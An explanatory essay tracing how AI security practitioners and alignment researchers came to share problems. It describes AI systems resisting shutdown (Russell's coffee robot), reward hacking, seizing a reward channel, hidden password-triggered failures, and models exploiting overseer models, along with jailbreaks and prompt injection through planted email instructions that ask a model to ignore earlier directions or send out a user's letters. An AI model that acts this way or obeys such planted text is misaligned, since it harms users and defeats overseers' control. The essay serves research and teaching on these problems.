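# How AI security practitioners and AI alignment researchers came to share problems

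## Who are the two communities, and what does each mean by safety and security?

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. AI alignment is a research field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For most of their history, the two fields had little to do with each other. Security staff defended against people such as thieves, spies, saboteurs and dishonest employees. Alignment researchers worried that an AI system could do harm without being attacked, because its builders had described its task badly or because training had given it a goal they never chose.

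Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave the two fields problems in common. Anyone who can type can try to manipulate such a model, and a thief can copy its weights, the learned numbers it consists of. Companies also run models as agents, which use tools such as email or a command line over many steps, so somebody has to monitor them. People from both fields now work on all of these problems, and some on each side ask whether a company should guard against its own model as it would against an employee who might betray it. The two groups have different training and different ideas of what counts as proof, and they often mean different things by "safety" and "security".

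### Alignment researchers

Interest in the problem grew from the mid-2000s. According to Lin, Sun and Shroff's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), "AI safety" then mostly meant ensuring that hypothetical machines with human or greater ability would benefit humanity. Francis Rhys Ward, who had moved from safety engineering into research on how AI can learn human values, described the resulting field in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). The field's main centres were then the companies DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

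Ward illustrates the core worry with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off. The problem is the robot's goal, not a bug in the code or an intruder, and it is probably impossible to write a better goal that covers everything people care about.

AI safety grew up partly outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), traces the field to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that the field still had no conference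 of its own, only regular workshops at the big machine learning meetings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage but perhaps lacking some of its strengths.

A good result in this field teaches researchers something about systems that do not exist yet. In the early years, such results were usually arguments from decision theory or game theory. Later, they came from experiments on present models, which researchers run, as Ward puts it, to gain insight into future ones. These results are hard to check because the future systems cannot be tested yet. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticizes the community for relying heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial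 testing.

### Security practitioners

Many more people work in security than in alignment. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, Harriet Farlow puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5 million. Farlow worked on AI at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and did a doctorate on attacks on machine learning. Security practitioners keep up with their field through blogs, YouTube channels and BSides, a series of community-run conferences. Few of them read LessWrong, the web forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Their employers pay them to prevent ransomware attacks, data leaks, regulatory breaches and public embarrassment. Farlow reports that many are also tired of AI after a decade of being pitched supposedly revolutionary products.

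Her account needs some care because she sells an AI security course, as she says herself, and many of the professionals she describes are her paying students. The post on LessWrong also carries an automated rejection notice citing the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. Still, it is a rare first-hand description by someone who has worked on both sides, and its more ordinary claims, about where people meet and what employers pay for, are easy to believe.

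Alignment researchers argue about evidence in public, often before an experiment has finished, while security practitioners keep secrets as part of their job. When Farlow founded her company, Mileva Security Labs, in 2023, she had trouble finding customers because "the only evidence for this was classified", as she told UNSW BusinessThink for its profile *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*.

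A good result in security is a working attack on a real system, or a defence that survives when skilled people try to break it. The profession has established practices for this work, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes those that matter to red teams, the groups that attack an organisation at its own request to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Before a test, the red team and the client sign rules of engagement, which fix what the testers may attack and how. The testers imitate a specific kind of opponent, using the means that opponent would probably have. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing.

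AI developers borrowed the term "red team" without most of these practices. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Every AI paper reported exploiting an AI component, and no conventional paper did. None of the AI papers reported the conventional stages of agreeing terms, scanning the target, looking for weak points and breaking into ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of team work mostly independently, each with its own researchers and conferences. Red teams do much of their work under confidentiality agreements, however, so the two kinds may differ less in practice than the published papers suggest.

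The two communities' shared meeting places are recent. In 2021, a workshop on security and safety at the machine learning conference ICLR called for joint work. Farlow recalls an AI Security Forum in 2023 as the first time she saw more than a handful of AI security people in one room. A similar event in February 2025 drew around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers, who discussed stolen model weights, hijacked agents and autonomous cyberattacks, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*.

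### Four contrasts between safety and security

Security practitioners begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what that opponent can do. A lock may be adequate if the threat model includes only passing burglars, but useless if it also includes the locksmith. Alignment researchers often work without a threat model, and this causes much of the friction between the fields.

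*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), by a Princeton-led group, is the fullest comparison of the two traditions and describes four ways they differ. It treats alignment as one problem within safety, along with honesty, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and human control over autonomous systems.

People who work on safety try to stop a system from harming the world around it. For example, a self-driving car could hit a pedestrian, a chatbot could mislead its users, or a future AI system could be beyond anyone's control. People who work on security protect the system itself from malicious outsiders. Their traditional goals are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter the system or its data) and availability (they cannot stop it from working). For an AI model, these goals include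 keeping secret training data from leaking, stopping attackers from corrupting training data, and defending against inputs altered to cause errors.

Qi and colleagues use this contrast to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. Researchers would show that a jailbroken model gave instructions for a bomb, and critics would reply that the instructions were too naive and impractical to put anyone in danger. To a security researcher, a guardrail that an outsider can break has failed, whatever the model then produces, and it is better to discover this before models can do serious harm. The critics had a fair point about the models of 2024, but it no longer holds. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

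Safety work has mostly dealt with accidents, such as those caused by a badly specified goal or a road condition missing from the training data. Security work assumes an opponent who acts on purpose and adapts. This difference affects how people judge a safeguard. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers so that the models refuse harmful requests. This reduces harm from ordinary use, but determined attackers get around it. Qi and colleagues object to the common inference that such training is therefore worthless. They argue that it succeeds under one threat model and fails under another, and that developers should report both results. They also acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as an attack, since many of the people who drove Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks were playing.

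**Average case or worst case.** Someone who studies accidents can collect data and estimate how often each fault occurs. The natural aim is then to make the average loss small. If θ stands for the model's settings, x for an input and L(θ, x) for the harm that results, the safety engineer looks for

the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, x), over inputs x as they occur in ordinary use.

An attacker picks the input. The security engineer therefore looks for

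the θ that minimises the maximum of L(θ, x), over every input x that the attacker is able to supply.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by noting that a failure that happens by chance once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop lets a chatbot approve refunds, and a certain odd string of characters makes it approve any claim, at a cost of £100 each time. Ordinary customers happen to type the string in one conversation out of a million. With two million conversations a month, the shop loses about £200 a month, and a sensible manager might leave the fault alone.

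Then somebody discovers the string and types it in every conversation. It works every time, so two thousand conversations cost the shop £200,000. The software and its fault are the same, but the probability of failure per conversation has risen from one in a million to 100%.

Now suppose the shop retrains the chatbot so that customers stumble on the fault only once in ten million conversations. The chatbot is ten times safer on average, but if the string still works, the attacker can use it as before. Rarity gives some protection only while the attacker has to search for the fault, and not much even then. A million blind attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would hit the fault with a probability of about 63 per cent, and a program can easily make that many. Real attackers do not search blindly, and they share what they find.

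The example assumes that the attacker can cause the trigger. If the refund fault came from a random memory error that nobody outside could induce, it would stay a one-in-a-million event and the average would be the right measure. So the choice between the two ways of reasoning depends on the threat model. The same choice arises in alignment, and neither formula settles it. A model that had a goal of its own, and could recognise the rare situation in which acting on it would succeed, would behave more like the attacker than like the customers.

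The same contrast explains why the fields judge defences differently. Security researchers often consider a defence discredited after one successful attack designed for it, while safety researchers value partial improvements. For example, Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers much more reliable against ordinary blur and noise.

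Older industries assign safety and security to different people. In aviation, safety rules cover maintenance and operating procedures, while security means passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. Funders of AI research have copied this division. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, which the defence research agency DARPA funded under another programme. Dividing the work this way can leave some risks unaddressed. American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found it necessary to issue guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity as well.

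Courts may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model with no guardrails, after which the model does tangible harm. In the United States, the company could well be liable. They then imagine a second company that follows best practice, but a user deliberately bypasses its guardrails and does the same harm. The user's act may break the chain of causation between the company and the victim. The company can also argue that there was no industry standard to breach, since nobody has a reliable defence against jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues stress that the law here is unsettled. If it did develop this way, developers would have a reason to describe their failures as attacks.

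### Where the definitions part

Qi and colleagues sort problems by the direction of harm, which runs from the system outwards in safety and from outside into the system in security. Lin and colleagues sort them by intent, using safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attacks, in which an adversary exploits a vulnerability to get at an asset.

They explain the idea with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the text. Bob recalculates it, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches a correct checksum for the new text. To detect her changes, Bob needs Alice to attach a code that depends on a secret key only the two of them hold. Bob wants the message as Alice wrote it in both cases, but guarding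 against an attacker requires a different tool from guarding against noise.

The two schemes agree on many problems but not on misuse, for example when a model that has no rule against helping with fraud does so at a criminal's request. The harm flows outwards, so under the direction test this is a safety matter. The harm is also deliberate, which suggests security under the intent test, except that nobody has attacked the model or anything belonging to it. Lin and colleagues concede that misuse often belongs to both fields. Rescorla avoids the difficulty by listing three separate problems: AI systems that misbehave with no adversary present, attackers who control what a system does, and attackers who use a system as a tool.

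A misaligned model fits the distinction between safety and security even less well. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because the developers did not intend them. Yet if such a model works against its developers, hiding its actions and looking for gaps in their controls, it behaves like an adversary. The classification then depends on whether the developers' intent or the model's should count. Sinha and colleagues note that this situation differs greatly from ordinary security threat models because the software itself acts as the attacker. They see insider threat modelling as the nearest parallel.

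The boundary is uncertain enough that people disagree about which field contains the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda that Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, concentrated on accidents and treated security as a closely related field. Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems inside AI safety in 2021. In 2023, the security researcher Joseph Thacker put safety inside security, while the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued for keeping alignment, system safety and security separate. Farlow has gone further than Thacker in one respect, giving a conference talk whose title describes all of cybersecurity as "a subset of AI security" (listed on Black Hat MEA's page *Harriet Farlow*).

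In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. Under that definition, much security work is already safety work. They find the definition appealing but in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Safety engineers, who certify aircraft and industrial machinery, used the word "safety" before either community did, and they have a different method, which starts from hazards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) supports their approach, arguing that a threat is one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can often incorporate a threat model.

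Some of the disagreement is only about labels, but labels affect what people look for. Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the model. A word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks under another name. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives a more concrete example from Chinese, in which *anquan* means both safety and security. A manufacturer claims that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard it has identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and changes the threshold at which the car recognises an obstacle. This security failure makes the safety claim false. Reviewers whose documents use only *anquan* may check the list of hazards thoroughly and never ask for a threat model. Zhao proposes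 a separate Chinese term for security, *anbao*. English has both words, yet the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" is also ambiguous. When Farlow asks security professionals what they mean by it, they describe three quite different jobs, along with the surrounding compliance and privacy work.

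AI security can mean three different jobs. The first is securing AI systems, which means stopping outsiders from manipulating a model, corrupting its training data or extracting secrets from it. The second is using AI for attack and defence, such as finding flaws in other people's software to repair or exploit them. The third is securing the laboratories, so that spies and saboteurs cannot reach the most advanced models. These jobs call for different skills, and success at one may do nothing for the others. Better security at a laboratory, for example, will not stop outsiders from manipulating a bank's chatbot.

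The answers did not include concern about misaligned AI. Farlow compares them with the open problems that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, lists under AI security. The list includes protecting against outside attackers, keeping highly capable systems controllable, and building the governance to restrain dangerous ones. In her experience, most security professionals identify strongly only with protecting against attackers. She does not think they reject the rest, but nobody pays them to work on it.

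Specialists have begun to widen the term to cover both lists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a decade ago the field mainly studied inputs that fool classifiers and the corruption of training data. Its own definition covers all three of the jobs above and adds a fourth, the use of information security techniques "to contain and control potentially malicious AI agents". The mix of authors helps explain the addition, as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the report with people from the policy institute RAND and the security company Irregular. Several authors also work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, as the report discloses, and a wide definition could help those companies' sales.

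Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a shared vocabulary as the ninth most cost-effective thing the field could work on. The report recommends a living glossary and joint workshops, but warns against standardising terms too early, because some disagreements over terms reflect disagreements about the problem itself.

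## Did early alignment researchers think of alignment as a security problem?

Some early alignment researchers thought of alignment as a security problem, but the field's best-known research agendas treated it as a matter of preventing accidents. LessWrong's *computer security and cryptography*, an index of forum posts, shows that interest in security began early. Paul Christiano, later one of the field's leading researchers, wrote about cryptographic boxes for an unfriendly AI in about 2010. Around 2012, Wei Dai asked whether people should work on security instead of making AI friendly. Over the next decade, researchers disagreed about whether alignment involves an adversary and, if so, who or what it is.

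### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Their models were image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than ε.

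The limit ε is low enough that a person sees no difference between the two images. Someone who has the model can find the change δ without much difficulty. Training a network means calculating how each weight affects the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

A security researcher sees an attack here and asks who could carry it out. Someone who wants a camera to misread a road sign has no reason to stay within the limit ε. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, points out that real attackers can also rotate an image, add a conspicuous patch or search ordinary photographs for one that the model gets wrong.

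An alignment researcher worries more that the classifier learned something other than what a bus looks like, as the error shows. What it learned usually gives the same answers, so it did well on its test images and its developers didn't notice the difference. A model that seems to have learned honesty might have the same fault, and ordinary testing would not expose it.

A decade of work on defences made the attacks harder without stopping them. In 2022, DensePure, the best defence with a mathematical guarantee, could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of images in a standard set of photographs against any change within a very small limit. The figure fell to 54.6% when the limit was tripled, though people still wouldn't notice changes that small. The best ordinary classifier labelled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly.

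### The accident agendas of 2016

On the first page of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed security with privacy, fairness and economics as work that they supported but would not cover. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They also wanted to shift discussion from speculation about superintelligence to problems that researchers could study on existing systems.

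"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that can arise without an attacker. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt, or disable its vision because it earns reward for seeing no mess. It might throw away somebody's phone because asking the owner every time would take too long. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and it might use methods learned on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office.

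The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an agenda with a similar outlook, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The two main obstacles it named were choosing the right objective and designing a system that avoids harm even when its objective does not quite match what its designer wanted.

Yet Amodei and colleagues drew on computer security when they discussed reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Their opening example is an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow is a classic software flaw in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers use such flaws to change values they should not be able to reach. The agent could use one to give itself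 an enormous reward, and from its point of view this would be as valid as any other strategy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the relationship between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial "in some sense". The system keeps trying new ways to get reward, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. If a neural network calculates the reward, the system can earn reward without doing the intended task by finding an adversarial example against that network.

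Amodei and colleagues suggested several remedies that a security engineer would have recognised. Developers could check critical code by mathematical proof, or use a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the agent away from its reward signal. They could also set trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploited one. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and cause harm elsewhere in less obvious ways. They were describing an intelligent opponent, although they called their subject accidents.

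### Christiano's claim that the problems are the same

Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and went much further the same year in an essay called *Security and Alignment*. He claimed there that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa, a passage quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*. In a forum post on the same theme, he called the two sets of problems "basically the same". He credited much of the view to "Ian at OpenAI", presumably Ian Goodfellow, who had worked with Szegedy on the 2013 paper. Goodfellow reportedly expected that people who could solve the security problems could also solve alignment.

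Christiano gave two reasons. First, a system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that hold up when people try to interfere with them. Second, if a system has a flaw that could one day cause a serious failure without an attacker, somebody will probably exploit it to cause that failure on purpose first.

Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent on its managers' ratings, and the agent learns to prefer offers with thorough paperwork over offers that are good. Nobody notices, because the two nearly always go together. Then a dishonest supplier works out the preference and sends bad goods with excellent paperwork. The company discovers the problem as a case of fraud, but the underlying flaw is the agent's misaligned objective.

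Christiano also thought security problems were a better way to present the subject because they sounded less exotic. He said this was not a sleight of hand, since he did expect the technical problems to arise in security first.

Dai hoped that Christiano was wrong, since security against a cleverer adversary might be unattainable. Christiano replied that he wanted only systems that could withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computers could run, since a strong enough adversary can always break into the building. Dai did not see how this made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but nobody knows how to put "no smarter than the best AI" into a proof. The other is to find the flaws before the adversary does, which fails if the adversary is even slightly smarter than the people searching.

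Christiano thought adversarial training was the only viable approach. In his proposal, a red team gets access to a trained system and tries to invent a believable situation in which the system would fail disastrously. Whatever the team finds goes into the next round of training, and the rounds continue until the team finds nothing. Dai objected that a different AI might find kinds of flaws the team had missed. A person also has to tell the team which outcomes count as disasters, and some disasters may be too subtle for that person to recognise.

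Christiano's answer was to improve a system's robustness in repeated steps, and he compared this with improving its reliability. Voting gives a simple picture of the reliability case. Suppose that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a certain question with probability p = 0.1, at random. If it answers three times and the majority wins, the result is unacceptable only when at least two answers are, which has probability

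3p² − 2p³ = 0.028.

Replacing each of the three single answers with one of these voting groups lowers the probability to about 0.0023, and another round lowers it to about 0.000016. But voting doesn't help with questions that the model gets wrong every time, and those are the questions an attacker wants. Christiano hoped for a procedure that would make such inputs harder to find with each round. He conceded that it would not fix flaws that the learning process introduced, and that there might be a limit to how robust any given model could become. He claimed only to have an approach that researchers could either get to work or show to be unworkable.

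Another participant in the discussion agreed that many alignment problems would appear first as security problems, but doubted that this was true in general. For example, an AI system might fail only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders would struggle to find the password, so no attack would give early warning. The system could also choose when to fail by waiting for an event that outsiders cannot easily bring about because the computation is too hard.

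This is the strongest of the objections because it concerns an advantage that a misaligned model has over any outsider. Security has a near equivalent, in which an attacker plants a secret trigger in a model by altering its training data, but that attacker needs access to the data. A model that formed such a plan by itself would need no one's help, and practice against outside attackers might never reveal the plan.

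Another objection was that the comparison with security leaves out human values. Security engineers write down a few general principles, whereas some alignment researchers wanted AI systems to learn in detail what people care about. If everyone came to think of alignment as security, they might forget about learning values. Christiano replied that a gap between a system's values and human values would most likely cause trouble in a situation that an adversary had designed. He agreed that today's security has no close equivalent to learning detailed values, but he doubted that it was critical. He thought it mattered more that AI systems act effectively while people keep control of what they do later. His critic answered that giving an AI system detailed values from the start protects this arrangement from manipulation by the system. Detailed values could be left for later if people were able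 to control the system without them, but the critic doubted that they could, at least with an AI capable enough to prevent the dangers from other AIs.

### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also compared alignment with security, but he was mainly interested in how security experts think. The "security mindset" is the habit of looking at a design and asking how someone could make it fail. Yudkowsky explained it in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue in which one character asks why security differs from ordinary debugging.

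Coral, who understands security, answers with a calculation. A program that reads one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it do something its designer did not intend, and that the program receives a billion inputs a second. If the inputs are random, the chance that any one of them is bad is

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰,

so the average wait for a bad one is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. No amount of random testing would reveal the fault, yet an attacker who understands the program can work out what a bad input has to look like and build one.

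Yudkowsky distinguished the security mindset from ordinary paranoia, which means only adding a defence against each attack one thinks of. In an early 2023 podcast interview quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he used the example of stored passwords. An ordinarily careful engineer encrypts the password file, but anyone who steals the key can then read every password. A better engineer assumes that the file will leak and stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that the system can compare with a new login but cannot easily turn back into the password. The engineer also mixes a random "salt" into each hash, so that a thief has to attack every password separately. Yudkowsky suggested that people who could think of this from scratch might try working on alignment.

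In alignment, the clever searcher may be the AI system itself. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to create, uses the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the channel and train the agent by rewarding it. Someone with a security mindset asks what else would raise the numbers, and one answer is that AIXI could seize control of the channel.

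But *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) quotes a passage from the same entry which says that AI developers should never end up facing an adversary of superhuman intelligence, because nobody could know that a defence against it would hold. This rule has no strong counterpart in computer security, since security practitioners cannot choose whether they have enemies, while AI developers can try not to create one. On this view, developers need a security expert's caution mainly while they design the system, so that they never have to fight it.

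*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that capable AI will force its developers to become security experts. Stuart Russell had compared alignment to making bridges stay up, which is simply part of building bridges. The essay replies that a slightly wrong AI system is like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them and waits for a chance to collapse. Better tools for inspecting a model may not be enough, just as watching one office block in a prison may not stop an escape. The prisoners there will work better, but one who was digging a tunnel can move to the next block.

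A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that if developers detect signs of a hostile goal early and prevent it from developing, no powerful adversary will be working against the detector. Developers would then need a detector that very rarely fails by chance, which is difficult but easier than building one that withstands a superhuman attack. The commenter assumed that AI would improve gradually, and expected to be much less optimistic if progress came in a sudden jump.

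The alignment researcher Quintin Pope made a broader objection in 2023. Security experts have good instincts about opponents who look for flaws and exploit them, but Pope saw no such opponent in training, where mathematical rules govern how a network learns. He also thought that researchers had made enormous progress in getting models to learn what their designers meant. One experiment with the language model RoBERTa had found that longer pretraining made it more likely to learn a rule of grammar from limited examples, while a less trained model relied on superficial shortcuts. Pope added that a security mindset would be terrible for raising children with good values.

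Pope accepted that a misaligned AI system would be an intelligent adversary, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. One critic replied that this was exactly why the mindset was needed. Training searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the developers' choice of data and scoring rule determines whether the result is an adversary. If most choices lead to a misaligned system, developers need the mindset before they start, but if most lead to something close to what they wanted, as Pope's evidence suggested, it would probably mislead them. Experience in computer security cannot settle which of these is true, because the answer depends on how neural networks learn.

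Other critics judged the people who borrowed security's language by security's own standards. A LessWrong user called lc wanted alignment researchers to demand working attacks, as security researchers do, and to give credit only to people who had made something fail, preferably a real product but at least a toy program. Another user complained that almost nobody had demonstrated a failure of an alignment method in this way.

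### Models that exploit their overseers

Most plans for alignment use one model to help train or check another. For example, developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued, without assuming a scheming AI, that such plans fail if the main model can exploit the helper model, and that it probably can.

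Training a model for high scores rewards it for whatever raises the score, including the helper's mistakes. Reward models sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so developers limit how far the main model may drift from its starting point. In a common version of this method, the main model π learns to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training, KL measures how differently the two models write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages gibberish without repairing the reward model. And although nothing in the training process thinks back, as Pope said, an unthinking search for high scores still finds the helper's weaknesses.

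According to the essay, the danger depends on the main model's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. The incentive is high when the helper's score is the training signal. It is lower when developers use the helper only for a final inspection, because the main model isn't trained against it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed inspection. It will adjust the training and inspect again, and each attempt gives the model another chance to pass for the wrong reason.

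Many alignment researchers had assumed that models would become robust as they became more capable. The essay's main evidence against this comes from the board game Go. Its authors had trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. A later adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, though KataGo is far above human level when it examines only 2,048. After a few games, a person on the team learned to use the same strategy against another program, Leela Zero.

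Go is a game with fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Still, Go is a fairly hard test of the argument, because Go programs are designed to withstand an opponent. The essay also mentions a 2022 study in which language models remained exploitable after extensive adversarial training. It acknowledges that developers can correct a helper during training if they notice the exploitation in time. This works only while people can recognise the trick, and in one training process human judges had already been fooled by a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

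The essay gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The low odds of an early solution mattered because a company can protect a model from outsiders by disconnecting it from the internet, but it cannot disconnect a helper from the model that the helper has to inspect. The essay therefore considered alignment methods that would still work with exploitable helpers more promising than trying to make the helpers impossible to exploit.

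## Why did both communities end up working on jailbreaks and prompt injection?

From 2022 onwards, anyone could attack a leading AI model by typing to it, and each community recognised one of its own problems in these attacks. Alignment researchers had helped to invent the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets round that training with a few lines of text. Security practitioners recognised prompt injection as a flaw they had spent years removing from ordinary software.

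In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer by getting the model to break the developer's rules. In prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read on the user's behalf, and the user may never see them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two by their victims. Jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data or altering their files.

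The two attacks also need different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak without anyone losing anything of value. Under prompt injection, the user is honest and has a legitimate task. As *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent that stops whenever it meets suspicious text leaves that task unfinished. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it.

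Usage varies, however. Some developers use "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions that rank above the user's own, which is close to a jailbreak. They call the outsider's attack "indirect" prompt injection.

### How an instruction in an email reaches the model

Suppose Anna asks an email assistant to summarise her new messages. One message, from a stranger, ends with a sentence asking any AI system that reads it to finish with a pancake recipe.

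The software around the model fetches the messages, then combines the developer's standing instructions, Anna's request and the messages, including the stranger's, into one long text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model the whole sequence. The model writes its reply one token at a time, calculating each from everything that came before. In training it learned that a helpful reply usually fulfills the requests in the text. The stranger asked for a recipe, so Anna's summary may end with one.

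A recipe is harmless, but if the assistant can also send email, the stranger could ask for copies of Anna's letters in the same way.

Developers try to separate their own instructions, the user's request and retrieved text by putting markers around each to show where it came from. They also train the model to give the developer's and user's words more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, attackers can write text that imitates them, and the model's learned tendency to follow them can fail. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security told a security conference that models still had no reliable way to enforce a boundary between the three parts (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

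Conventional software does have such a boundary. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username, an attacker can type a "name" containing punctuation that ends the name and begins a new command, perhaps one that deletes the list of users. This is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Nobody has found a way to guarantee this separation in a language model.

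### From a prank to a research subject

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, could follow instructions in the sentence instead. If the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the earlier directions and write a mocking phrase, GPT-3 wrote the phrase. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He considered it a security flaw in the products that developers were already building by pasting users' text into prompts.

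People proposed several fixes, but others soon found ways around them. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, and another user found wording that still got through. Some people suggested asking a second model whether an attack had occurred, but the attacker could address a message to that model too. Willison wanted an equivalent of the SQL remedy, which would send instructions and data to the model separately. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately but was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison thought this remedy was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were then built.

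Prompt injection was unsettling for someone with a security background. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!"

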